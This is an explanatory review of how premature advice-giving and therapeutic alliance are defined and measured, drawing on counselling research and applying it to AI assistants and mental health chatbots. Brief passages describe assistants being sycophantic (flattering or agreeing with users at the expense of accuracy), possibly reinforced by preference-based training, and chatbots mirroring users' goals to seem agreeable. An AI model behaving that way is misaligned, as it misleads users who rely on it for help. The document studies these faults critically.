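# Measuring premature problem-solving and alliance quality in conversations with AI assistants

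## What are premature problem-solving and alliance, and how are they measured?

Premature problem-solving means giving solutions, advice or action plans before exploring the situation of the person who needs help. Alliance means the working relationship between a helper and a client, which consists of their agreement on goals, their agreement on tasks, and their personal bond. Both ideas come from counselling and psychotherapy, where researchers have long used questionnaires and systems for labelling what a helper says. They are now relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which use a large language model (LLM) to generate replies, because people ask these assistants for help with personal problems such as insomnia, grief and failing marriages.

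Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has slept badly since her mother moved in in March, and that she is worn out. The assistant replies that this sounds exhausting and suggests keeping a fixed bedtime, avoiding coffee after noon, leaving her phone outside the bedroom, breathing slowly, writing down her worries, sharing her mother's care with relatives, and seeing a doctor if the problem lasts. She answers, "Thanks, I'll try that."

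Every tip is sensible, but the assistant knew almost nothing about the daughter's situation. Her mother has dementia and gets up at night. The phone has to stay beside the bed because it is the monitor for her mother's room. The daughter gave up coffee in April. Her only other relative is a brother who has stopped answering her calls, and she wrote because he ignored one that afternoon. Asking "What keeps you awake?" would have brought out much of this. Her thanks are also weak evidence that the list helped. Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, warn counsellors that quick fixes often repeat what the client has already tried, and that some clients pretend to agree to make the helper stop.

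### Advice before exploration

Premature problem-solving means offering a solution after too little exploration. Exploration includes questions and reflections, which are statements that restate what the person said or meant. This definition adapts one from *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), a study at Imperial College London.

How much exploration is enough depends on the case. Someone who asks how long melatonin takes to work needs only an answer. Another user might open with six hundred words about the mother, the brother, the coffee and the phone. Advice in the next turn could then be well timed, because the user has already done the exploring. An assistant could ask five questions about bedroom temperature and still know nothing that matters. So the position of the first piece of advice is only a rough guide to whether it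 was premature. A careful judge has to look at what the user had said by then and whether the advice fits it.

The clinical precursor of this idea is the righting reflex, a term from motivational interviewing. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this counselling style for people who have mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. A 2019 manual from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, describes the reflex as a "natural impulse to jump into action" and steer the client towards a particular change. Lundahl and Burke use a newer name, the fixing reflex.

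In Psychwire's training video *The Righting Reflex*, Rollnick compares the reflex to a mother correcting each move her child makes on a puzzle. The puzzle gets done, but the child learns nothing about solving it. Rollnick says that in counselling the habit spoils the conversation, clients tend to shut down, and outcomes suffer.

Premature problem-solving is thought to backfire when the client is ambivalent about changing. A client who half wants to drink less has reasons for and against it. When the counsellor argues for change, the client is likely to argue against it, and so hears herself defending her drinking. Motivational interviewing therefore puts planning last, after the counsellor has built a relationship, agreed on a focus and drawn out the client's own reasons for change. A first reply that lists tips skips these earlier steps. SAMHSA has a separate term, the "premature focus trap",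 for pushing an agenda before the client is ready, and gives the example of a counsellor who starts solving problems before a strong alliance exists.

The objection to early advice is older than the term. The psychologist Thomas Gordon listed twelve "roadblocks" to listening. UNC School of Medicine (2025) uses the list in teaching, with advice, suggestions and solutions third, and explains that such responses get in the way of clients exploring their own motives and plans.

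All of these writers accept that counsellors can eventually give advice. Rollnick explicitly distinguishes skilful advice from the reflex. Lundahl and Burke teach a routine called Ask–Offer–Ask, in which the counsellor first finds out what the client already knows and thinks, then asks permission and offers an idea, then asks how the idea fits. They suggest spending 80% of the time on the first step, though they call that proportion untested.

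The concept changes somewhat when it is applied to software rather than counsellors. In a counsellor, the reflex is an impulse, which Psychwire traces to the wish to help, professional training that rewards having answers, and pressure to be seen as effective. An assistant's reply can have the same form without any impulse behind it, so there is good reason to define the error by what appears in the conversation. The explanation of the harm may not carry over either. The woman with the sleepless nights is not ambivalent about sleeping, so if the seven tips harm her, it is probably because they miss her situation. Evidence about drinkers who argue back would not show that kind of harm.

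Early advice often occurs alongside other faults, and if a measure combines them, researchers cannot tell which one did the damage. Verbosity is excess length. A premature solution can be as short as "Have you tried melatonin?", and a verbose reply can spend three paragraphs restating the user's feelings without offering a solution. False reassurance plays down a worry without grounds and proposes no action, as in "I'm sure your brother will come round". Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An assistant that told the woman her brother was plainly selfish, after hearing only her side, would be sycophantic without offering any advice. Gordon's list has separate entries for advising, praising and reassuring (Gordon Training International, 2018). Fonseca and colleagues likewise count long turns and false reassurance separately from early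 solutions.

Premature problem-solving is hard to judge when a user demands tips at once. A list of tips is then what the user asked for, so a coder who calls it premature is claiming that the request was a poor guide to what the user needed. That is sometimes true, but if a coding manual counted every such list as an error, coders would be overruling users about their own conversations.

### Goals, tasks and bond

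Alliance is a broader notion, and most researchers use the psychologist Edward Bordin's account of it. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) proposed that all psychotherapies share three features. The first is agreement on the goals of the work. The second is the tasks that each person takes on. For example, a psychoanalyst has the patient say whatever comes to mind, while a behaviour therapist may have the patient keep a daily record of assertive acts. The third is the bond, the trust and attachment that the work requires. Bordin also proposed that a therapy's effectiveness depends in part, if not entirely, on the strength of this alliance.

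Of the three parts of the alliance, an early fix should damage agreement on tasks first. Bordin held that a task helps only so far as the therapist can "link the assigned task to the patient's sense of his difficulties". A tip is a task in this sense, and the assistant that told the woman to leave her phone outside the bedroom had no account of her difficulties to link it to. According to Horvath and Marx, helper and client must both see the tasks as relevant and effective. Agreement on goals may suffer as well, since the list was aimed at better sleep and she may have come about her brother. The bond seems less exposed, at least at the start, because a person can find a helper kind even if the advice seems useless.

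Some indirect evidence fits that order. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures* analysed 221 client records from a training clinic. Disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely than a weakening bond to end in a rupture, a moment when the alliance comes under strain. The records concern human therapists and disagreements of every kind, so they support the general idea but do not test early advice itself.

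A questionnaire may also be unable to pick out damage to tasks alone. *Representation Learning for Interpersonal and Multimodal Behavior Dynamics* used ratings that clients and therapists gave after each session, and merged the task and goal scores because they were so highly correlated. Task and goal scores will probably fall together, and by more than bond scores.

A low task score is ambiguous in another way, because too little advice can also produce it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied 793 text-based counselling sessions on a Chinese platform and had experts explain the clients' ratings from the transcripts. One client gave a low rating for having a clearer idea of what to change. The counsellor had mostly encouraged the client to talk and suggested nothing to do, and the client said in the session that it had not been worth the cost. Bordin also noted that some therapists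 had succeeded with poor patients, and suspected this was because they dealt with the "mundane" problems of getting by before turning to thoughts and feelings. An assistant would likewise get the task wrong if it explored a user's childhood when the user needed a form filled in.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to software. Bordin thought that an alliance could form outside therapy, between anyone who seeks change and a "change agent", such as a teacher or community leader. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance*, a qualitative study, uses that wording to justify extending the concept to smartphone apps. In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) object that current chatbots only imitate an alliance, because real agreement requires that someone could have disagreed. The chatbots repeat the user's goal back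 ("goal mirroring") where a therapist would negotiate it, and the user feels a bond because the system avoids friction.

This argument has little direct evidence behind it, and its strictest version is too demanding. Cadena and colleagues hold that agreement requires prior challenge or disagreement, but many clients and therapists settle on a goal in the first session without disagreeing. A weaker version still holds, because if an assistant would have endorsed any goal, a user's report that "we agree" carries less information than the same report about a therapist.

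### Questionnaires, codes and outcomes

Evidence about a helping conversation comes from three sources. The client can fill in a questionnaire, an observer can label or rate the transcript using a manual (a coded process measure), and researchers can check weeks later whether the client is better. These results can differ without any of them being wrong. The woman in the example might rate the assistant highly for its kindness, an observer might mark the seven tips as premature, and she might still be sleeping just as badly a month later.

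The most widely used alliance questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), whose 12-item short revised form (WAI-SR) gives separate scores for goals, tasks and bond. In their review *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) found that 73 of the 105 articles in their latest search used a questionnaire built from WAI items. They also explain that a questionnaire suits alliance better than line-by-line coding does, because alliance develops across the whole exchange and can't be located in a single response the way empathy can.

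By contrast, an observer can mark early advice, because it appears at a definite place in the transcript, after a definite amount of exploration. Observers using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), for instance, count helper behaviours such as questions and reflections and also give overall ratings. But observers cannot see what never came up. Someone coding the woman's conversation would not learn about the phone either, and could record only that the assistant had not asked.

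Later outcomes come closest to what people care about, but they are the hardest to trace to a conversation. The woman's sleep, for example, may improve because her mother goes into a care home.

Alliance ratings depend a good deal on who gives them. Li and colleagues compared clients' and counsellors' ratings of the same sessions and found correlations of 0.30 for goals, 0.30 for tasks and 0.22 for bond, where 1 means both ranked the sessions in the same order and 0 means no relation. Although the counsellors were trained and had taken part in the sessions, their ratings were a poor guide to the clients' views.

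Any of these measures can go wrong in several ways, one of which is being unreliable. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. For example, two observers reading the woman's conversation should either both flag the list or both leave it unflagged. Alliance questionnaires do well on a related measure, internal consistency, which is the degree to which answers to the items rise and fall together. Flückiger and colleagues report values of 0.81 to 0.87 for the four main questionnaires, out of a maximum of 1.

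Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is meant to measure. A program that flagged all advice in a first reply as premature would be perfectly reliable, but it would wrongly flag the answer to the user who opened with six hundred words. The alliance questionnaires look weaker on construct validity. Flückiger and colleagues report that the well-established ones share less than half their variance, which means they correlate at less than about 0.71, since shared variance is the square of the correlation. *Views of the therapeutic alliance* tested three alliance questionnaires on 176 clients and found that the way the clients' answers grouped together generally matched the intended parts of each questionnaire poorly.

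Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in two groups or settings. If users tick "often" for an assistant but would tick only "sometimes" for a therapist they trusted equally, the same score would reflect a weaker alliance with the assistant. This problem exists even within one course of human therapy. Flückiger and colleagues point to the item "I feel that my therapist appreciates me", which may mean one thing in an early session and something else after the conversation has turned to painful subjects. The difference in meaning could be greater with an assistant, because a user who agrees with that item might be reporting a belief about the program or just that the replies were polite.

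### Preference-based training

Assistants get many of their conversational habits from preference-based training. A developer starts with a model that can already produce text and has it write two or more replies to the same message. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better reply. From many such choices, the developer usually trains a reward model, which scores replies by how likely people would be to choose them, and then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and use the choices directly. Either way, features that choosers tend to like become more common, even if nobody set out to reward them. Cadena and colleagues describe chatbot flattery as a design meant to make systems seem useful and keep users coming back, but it could also emerge from this process unintentionally if choosers like it. The same could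 be true of replying with a list of tips. The person choosing usually didn't write the message, and chooses before anyone has tried the advice.

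## Between people, does early advice do harm, and does alliance do good?

Clients who report a stronger alliance with a human helper tend to do somewhat better, and the alliance probably causes part of the difference. The evidence that early advice does harm is weaker. People think less of advice that comes before any comfort or questions, but the main experiment on this did not follow up with anyone to see whether the advice left them worse off.

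### How well alliance predicts outcome

In their 2018 review, Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 clients. Alliance correlated with outcome at 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), so the two measures share about 8% of their variance. If both scores follow a bell curve, a client with an above-average alliance has about a 59% chance of an above-average outcome, compared with about 41% for a client with a below-average alliance. *Psychotherapy Works*, an overview from 2024, still uses this estimate.

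The 8% figure combines alliance ratings from every stage of therapy. Ratings from the first five sessions correlated with outcome at 0.22, which is about 5% of the variance, while ratings from the last few sessions correlated at 0.30. Clients near the end of therapy already have a good idea of whether it has worked, so the early correlation is the fairer test of whether alliance predicts outcome.

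The correlation between alliance and outcome seems to depend little on who does the rating. This matters because the same client often fills in both questionnaires, and clients who rate generously on both could inflate the correlation. It was 0.25 when clients rated the outcome and 0.22 when independent observers did, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was also 0.25 when clients rated the alliance and 0.22 when either therapists or observers did. The similarity across alliance raters is a bit surprising, because clients and counsellors agreed so poorly about the alliance in the Chinese text-counselling sessions. Their ratings may reflect different things, each of which has some bearing on the outcome.

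The type of therapy made little difference to the link between alliance and outcome too. Averages ranged from 0.20 for cognitive behavioural therapy to 0.28 for interpersonal therapy, and the differences could be due to chance. Therapy by internet, phone or video averaged 0.275 across 23 samples, though later work has found a weaker link. The link was clearly weaker for clients with substance use problems (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15). Much of the research on motivational interviewing comes from work on substance use, so the link is weakest in the field that has studied unwanted advice most closely.

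### Does alliance cause improvement?

A client who feels better after three sessions has good reason to trust her therapist. If alliance were only a result of such improvement, strengthening it would achieve nothing. This objection has some force because early improvement predicts final outcome so well. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.40 between the two, well above the figure for alliance. A related objection is that people with milder problems or an easier manner may both get on with their therapists and recover faster.

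Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically. In the 2018 review, 66 studies reported the correlation both with and without adjustment for clients' characteristics at the start or for early change. The correlation was 0.25 before adjustment and 0.22 after, which was not a significant difference. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, extended the comparison to 60 samples and 6,061 participants, and the association again remained after adjustment. However, adjustment only accounts for variables that researchers measured, and each team chose its own.

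Comparing each client with herself is a better method. If a client usually scores the alliance at 5 out of 7 but gives it a 6 after one session, researchers can check whether her symptoms are milder than usual for her at the start of the next session. Her personality, her history and the initial severity of her illness can't explain a difference, because they were the same in both weeks. Researchers can also check the reverse, whether a week of milder symptoms comes before a better alliance score.

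The 2020 session-by-session analysis did both, using raw data on sessions one to seven from 17 studies in nine countries, with 5,350 participants. In most of the studies, clients reported symptoms before a session and alliance after it, which helps show which change came first. A better alliance than usual preceded lower symptoms, and lower symptoms preceded a better alliance, a pattern Flückiger and colleagues describe as an upward spiral. The effect of alliance on the next session's symptoms was also stronger in clients whose alliance was generally high.

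So improvement does raise alliance, as the sceptics argued, but this doesn't account for the whole correlation. Some doubt remains, because comparing a client with herself over time controls for her stable traits but not for the events of a particular week. For example, a client who learns on the way to a session that her divorce is nearly settled may both rate that session warmly and sleep better afterwards.

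Differences between therapists give a little more support to the idea that alliance helps. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. Easy clients are unlikely to explain this unless some therapists get more of them. But therapists who build better alliances may also be better at other parts of the job.

An experiment would give stronger evidence, but no one can ethically assign clients to therapists who have been told to get on badly with them. Flückiger and colleagues make this point in their 2018 review, but still call alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor", meaning that it precedes and predicts improvement. This is a loose use of "causal". Alliance probably does contribute, but by less than 8%, because part of the correlation comes from improvement strengthening the alliance. All these clients were also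 receiving a treatment, so the figures don't show what a good alliance would do for someone whose helper had nothing useful to offer.

### Unasked advice in motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing has a detailed theory of how a helper's words affect what clients do later. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* divides it into a relational part (the counsellor's empathy and collaborative spirit) and a technical part (drawing out "change talk"). Change talk is anything a client says in favour of changing, such as "I can't keep waking up like this". Its opposite, sustain talk, is anything in favour of staying the same, such as "A drink is the only way I relax". According to the technical part, good counselling produces more change talk, which leads clients to change.

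To test this, researchers code recorded sessions. They count behaviours that the method recommends, such as open questions and reflections, and behaviours that it discourages, such as confronting, warning, and advising without permission. They also count the client's change talk and sustain talk, and they check weeks or months later whether the client is drinking less.

*A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) pooled 36 such studies with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who used more of the recommended behaviours heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40), probably because clients talk more overall in a session full of questions and reflections. Discouraged behaviours were correlated with more sustain talk (0.16) and had no reliable relation to change talk.

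Proportions, unlike counts, aren't inflated when people talk more in a session. A higher share of recommended counsellor behaviour was associated with a higher share of change talk (correlation 0.11), which was associated with less drinking, drug use or other risky behaviour later (−0.16). Both correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak. If counsellors' behaviour affected outcomes only through change talk, multiplying the two figures would give a negligible correlation of about −0.02 between recommended behaviour and later risky behaviour.

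Sustain talk on its own predicted worse outcomes (0.19), while change talk on its own did not reliably predict outcomes. A counsellor may therefore do more good by not provoking arguments against change than by drawing out arguments for it, which is roughly the point of the warning about the righting reflex. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, add that the types of statement within each category differ in how well they predict outcome, so some types may be stronger predictors than the category totals.

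The 2018 meta-analysis found no support for the relational part of the theory. One possible reason is that counsellors in clinical trials are all trained and supervised, so their empathy varies too little to predict much.

This is only weak evidence against early advice. Advice without permission is one item in a category that also includes confrontation and warnings, and the category as a whole could look harmful because of those. The coding also depends on permission rather than timing, so a counsellor who asks "May I suggest something?" in the first minute and then suggests something useless has done nothing that the method discourages. The client may also be influencing the counsellor, since a man who keeps defending his drinking is likely to provoke a lecture.

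### Comfort and questions before advice

Research on everyday support between friends tests the timing of advice more directly. *When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) proposed that a helper should first offer emotional support, then ask about the problem and help to analyse it, and only then advise. In the experiment, 572 students in the United States and 540 in China each read a transcript of a conversation with a friend about either a failed exam or an underpaid part-time job, and imagined being the one with the problem. The transcripts arranged the three steps in eleven ways, from advice alone to all three in every possible order. The students then rated the quality of the advice and their intention to follow it, from 1 to 7.

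| What the friend did besides advising | Quality of advice | Intention to follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort before the advice | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Comfort after the advice | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No comfort | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Questions and analysis before the advice | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Questions and analysis after the advice | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| No questions or analysis | 5.21 | 4.82 |

The transcripts in the "before" and "after" rows contained the same moves in a different order, so comparing those rows shows the effect of order. Putting the questions before the advice raised its rated quality by 0.61 points, about six tenths of a standard deviation. Questions that came after the advice did not raise its rated quality, which was slightly lower than with no questions at all. Comfort that came after the advice, however, seems to have been better than none. Order matters for measurement because a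 coder who only counted questions would give the same score to a friend who asked before advising and a friend who asked afterwards.

Feng directly compared the full recommended order with only one other order, in which the questions came before the comfort. Comfort first did better on both measures, but the printed means are puzzling. The recommended order has a quality score of 5.68, below the average of 5.74 for all the conversations with comfort before advice, and an intention score of 6.11, far above the corresponding 5.31. The figures for the two measures may have been swapped in print. If they were not, going straight from comfort to advice produced higher quality ratings, on average, than the full sequence did.

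The order of moves had much the same effect in both countries. American students rated the quality of advice that came with comfort or questions higher than students in the other country did, but they also rated the advice overall higher, by about the same amount.

The obvious reason to ask questions before giving advice is that the advice will be better. Feng's experiment can't show this, because the friend gave the same advice whether or not they asked questions first. For the woman who uses her phone to monitor her mother's room, the point of a question would be to change the advice. The experiment leaves out that benefit, so it probably understates the value of exploration.

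A follow-up, *Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions*, examined whether these effects arose because the adviser seemed considerate. Comfort before advice worked partly by showing regard for the recipient's wish to be liked and approved of. Neither this regard nor a sense that the conversation had followed the normal pattern explained the effect of asking questions first. That effect may instead have come from a belief that a friend who had asked questions must know what he was talking about.

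Feng's 2009 test of the same model, with European American participants, found no benefit from asking questions first. The 2014 transcripts were limited to mild problems, good advice, and people who had said they did not know what to do. Feng expects larger effects when nobody has asked for the advice or when the problem is more serious, such as cancer or job loss, but that still needs testing.

The larger gap is that the table contains only opinions about advice. Students said they were less likely to follow advice that came early, which is harmful if the advice is good but helpful if it is poor. We can't tell from the ratings which was the case.

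### When solutions help

Some evidence favours solutions. Problem-solving therapy is an established treatment for depression in which the client learns to define a problem, list possible solutions, choose one, try it and check the result. In 2018, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 30 randomised trials and found that it reduces depression in adults, though modestly in the better-run trials. This result is consistent with the warning about early fixes, because the therapy begins by defining the problem and leaves much of the search for solutions to the client. But the result counts against any measure that treats solutions as a fault in themselves.

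Practical replies from ordinary listeners can also help. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews three earlier studies in which problem-solving replies reduced people's negative feelings. Such replies include giving advice, giving information and reassessing the situation. Sympathetic replies instead made people feel more positive and closer to the listener.

Perhaps, then, a helper should match the support to the person. The psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed in 1990 that practical help suits troubles a person can do something about, and comfort suits troubles nobody can change, such as a death. Feng also cites several studies in which people's readiness for advice affected how they judged it. One of them, *Understanding advice in supportive interactions*, looked at advice people had received in real conversations rather than messages written by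 researchers.

Matching partly resolves the hard case of a user who demands tips at once. That user should get advice, but the helper may not know enough to give it. Feng argues that even requested advice is likely to fit badly, or to repeat what the person has already tried, if the helper has not looked into their situation. Asking one quick question before giving the tips would often satisfy both the user's request and the helper's need for information.

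### Feeling better and recovering

Matching support to what people want assumes that they want what will help them. Nils and Rimé tested something close to this assumption. They showed 89 people a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each participant then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling, who had received secret instructions while the film played.

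Half of the listeners had to be warm and sympathetic, and the other half detached. Within each half, some listeners offered a more hopeful way of looking at the film. They might point out that the footage had led to the closure of the cattle markets it showed, or that people are also capable of great kindness. The rest offered no opinions. Two days later the participants came back and watched the film again.

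Hearing a new perspective from the listener helped people recover. At the second viewing, participants who had been offered one rated the film's emotional impact at 5.70 out of 10, compared with 7.08 for the others. Sympathy did not help them recover. Straight after the conversation, people with a sympathetic listener were more upset by the film than people with a detached one (7.01 against 6.23), though this difference had gone by the second viewing. Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but those benefits had faded two days later.

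Participants' own ratings of how much the conversation had helped followed a different pattern. Those with a sympathetic listener rated it 4.51 out of 7, and those with a detached listener rated it 3.96. This difference is only suggestive, as it missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10). Rethinking, which had produced the recovery, made no significant difference to the ratings. Similarly, in earlier experiments that Nils and Rimé review, people who talked about an upsetting memory recovered no better than people who talked about something neutral, but they rated the session as more beneficial.

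This does not make a case for quick fixes. The listeners offered their new perspective within minutes, but everyone had watched the same film, and the experimenters had worked out in advance which thoughts would fit it. A listener who hears about a failing marriage for the first time has neither advantage. Distress over a film is also very different from grief or insomnia, and some participants may simply have repeated their friend's optimism on the form.

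People could get both comfort and recovery from the same conversation. Those who got both sympathy and a new perspective rated the film's impact at 6.09 on the second viewing, compared with 7.15 for those who got sympathy alone, and they rated the conversation more helpful than any other group did (4.62). Nils and Rimé suggest that in real life, sympathy may be most useful soon after an upsetting event and rethinking later, once the person is more open to it. Feng also recommends starting with comfort.

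The conversations people like can therefore differ from the ones that help them. A researcher who had asked participants only how close they felt to the listener, or how much the talk had helped, would have favoured the sympathetic listeners and missed the effect of rethinking. The question about closeness resembles the bond items on an alliance questionnaire, so a high bond score can occur without any recovery. This is consistent with the correlation between alliance and outcome in therapy, because the client and therapist also have to agree on goals and tasks, and the treatment can supply the rethinking that sympathy leaves out.

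## Can users rate their alliance with an assistant on a therapy questionnaire?

Users of mental health chatbots give average scores on the standard alliance questionnaire close to those of people who see human therapists, but this is weak evidence that the two relationships are alike. Only a small, willing minority of users answer, none of the studies below checked whether the items mean the same thing when the helper is software, and an assistant could get a high bond score just by being agreeable. The items about tasks look more useful for detecting premature problem-solving, although none of these studies used them for that.

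### Twelve items written about a therapist

The WAI-SR has 12 statements, four each on goals, tasks and bond. A client marks how often each one is true, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and the researcher averages the answers within each subscale and across all 12. To use it with a chatbot, researchers usually only replace "therapist" with the name of the product. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) did this for Wysa, an app that offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and reported the average answer to every statement.

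In one task item, the client rates whether the sessions have made it clearer to her how she might change. A therapy session has a beginning, an end and a purpose. A woman might ask a general assistant to plan meals, reword a letter to her mother's doctor and help her sleep, but these conversations are not sessions in that sense. She would have to decide which ones to count, and if she counted only the one about sleep, she would be rating a single list of tips.

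A goal item is a statement that client and therapist are working towards goals they have both agreed on. A client and therapist have either agreed on goals or they haven't, but a general assistant has no treatment plan. After identical conversations, one user could reasonably agree with the item because the assistant never objected to her requests, while another could reasonably disagree because goals never came up.

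The bond items cover whether the client believes the therapist likes them. A user who agrees may believe the program likes them or may just be responding to its politeness, and someone who relies on the assistant every day might still answer "seldom" because they think software can't like anyone. The same person can also hold more than one of these views. One Wysa user told the app that it had no emotions and then, in the same message, that "you go out of your way to help others".

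The wording fits some chatbots better than others. Clare, a mental health chatbot that people can phone or text, starts with a call in which users put their problems and goals in order. When an item mentions agreed goals, users who have had that call at least have something to think of, while ChatGPT users usually don't.

### What users have scored

For the Wysa study in December 2021, Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 new users, and 1,205 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression completed the questionnaire within five days of installing the app. Their average scores were 3.64 overall and 3.98 for bond. Two of the four authors worked for the company that makes Wysa. Unlike today's assistants, the app gave only replies that staff had written in advance, and it used AI to interpret what users typed, so a bond score of nearly 4 did not require a large language model.

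The individual items are more informative than the total of 3.64, which doesn't show that users rated the item closest to practical help lowest. They gave their highest average, 4.40, to the statement that they and Wysa respect each other, and their lowest, 2.92, to the one about being clearer on how to change. Few people would learn how to change in five days, so the low score doesn't reflect badly on Wysa.

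Only 226 people answered again three days later, and their average score was 3.75. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the most satisfied users may have been the most likely to reply.

Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, reported an average alliance score of 3.76 for Clare. Their survey began with 527 people who had responded to online advertisements, but the score comes from the 348 who answered the questionnaire three to five days later. At least one author is affiliated with the company behind Clare. Participants had to have completed one introductory call of about three to six minutes, so some ratings may be based on only a few minutes of contact.

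The same team followed these 348 users for eight weeks in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026). They had usable data from 53 users after four weeks and from 21 after eight.

| Chatbot and timing | People | Goal | Task | Bond | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wysa, within 5 days of installing | 1,205 | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Wysa, 3 days later | 226 | 3.70 | 3.50 | 4.05 | 3.75 |
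| Clare, after 3–5 days | 348 | 3.73 | 3.74 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| Clare, after 4 weeks | 53 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Clare, after 8 weeks | 21 | 3.21 | 3.20 | 3.61 | 3.34 |

People gave a higher score to a chatbot they used alongside human help. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, studied 88 caregivers in Argentina and Paraguay who attended parenting groups led by therapists and talked to an assistant called Pat between meetings. After four weeks, the caregivers rated their alliance with Pat at 4.10. The programme gave them shared goals and weekly tasks, which may explain the high score. The therapists may also have contributed to it, since they chose the modules and gave feedback on how caregivers used Pat.

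All of these products were built for the purpose. For general assistants, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, 2026) reports a Belgian survey of 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public who had used a chatbot for mental health support. ChatGPT was by far the most common choice, used by 96% of the students and 87% of the public. Respondents completed a six-item alliance scale with answers from 1 to 7. Students averaged 26.37 out of 42 and the public 29.11, or about 4.4 and 4.9 per item, where 4 is the midpoint.

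So people who use ChatGPT this way lean slightly towards agreeing that they have something like an alliance with it. The public were also more enthusiastic in general, with about 79% finding the conversations helpful, compared with 53% of the students. The alliance scale may therefore measure general satisfaction as much as goals, tasks or bond.

### Why similar averages don't show similar alliances

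Beatty and colleagues compared Wysa's bond score of 3.98 with scores of 4.00 for 88 people in outpatient therapy and 3.80 for 26 people in group CBT. They called the scores comparable but did not test this statistically. They also cite averages of 3.60 for face-to-face treatment of depression and 4.10 for a treatment that combined online and in-person CBT. The averages for human therapy span half a point on a five-point scale, so almost any moderately favourable rating would fall within that range.

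The Clare and Wysa papers also describe bond scores of 3.45 or more as "high". That threshold comes from a trial of treatments for chronic tinnitus, and neither paper shows that it separates good relationships with software from poor ones.

The respondents were not typical users either. Fewer than 2% of those invited ended up in the Wysa sample, though many of the rest may have had symptoms too mild to qualify. Respondents also answered inside the chat with Wysa, which may have raised their ratings, just as most people would be more generous if their therapist read the questionnaire aloud and waited for their reply.

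In the Clare study, dropout seems to have lowered later scores, although one would expect it to raise them because dissatisfied users leave. The 53 people who were still taking part after four weeks had averaged 3.20 at the start, which implies an average of about 3.86 for the 295 who dropped out. The 21 who lasted eight weeks had started lower still, at 2.91. People who felt a strong alliance in the first week were therefore less likely to stay.

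Distress is the most likely explanation, because more anxious and depressed users gave higher alliance scores (a correlation of 0.37), as did lonelier ones (0.25), and more distressed users were also more likely to leave. Early scores may partly measure how badly someone wanted help. Some people may also have got what they needed in two calls and had no reason to return. The follow-up data warrant some caution because the printed tables show three participants from Germany after eight weeks but none in the four-week group that supposedly included them.

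Alliance scores were related to chatbot use in opposite directions in two studies, so usage can't establish what the scores mean. In the Belgian survey, people with higher alliance scores used chatbots more often (correlations of 0.36 for students and 0.26 for the public). Among the 53 Clare users, those who sent more messages gave lower alliance scores (−0.28 to −0.36).

Even with identical samples, comparing the averages would require measurement invariance. The usual way to test for it is to treat each answer as the sum of three parts:

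answer = a + b × alliance + noise

Here *a* is the answer a person with an average alliance would give to the item, and *b* is how steeply the answer rises as the alliance gets stronger. Researchers fit this model to both groups at once. They first check that the same items belong together in each group, then that each item's *b* is the same in both groups, and then that its *a* is too. A difference in average scores reflects a difference in alliance only if all three hold.

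There are good reasons to expect *a* to differ. Suppose a chatbot's constant politeness adds half a point to every bond item, whatever the user thinks of the help. Wysa's 3.98 would then correspond to 3.48 for a therapist, barely above the "high" threshold. The bias could also be negative if many users refuse on principle to say that software likes them. Without a test, nobody knows the size or direction of the correction.

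None of these chatbot studies reports such a test. In their follow-up, Schäfer and colleagues say it is unclear whether the questionnaire measures an equivalent relationship with AI, and suggest that ratings may reflect expectations, satisfaction or a tendency to see the program as human.

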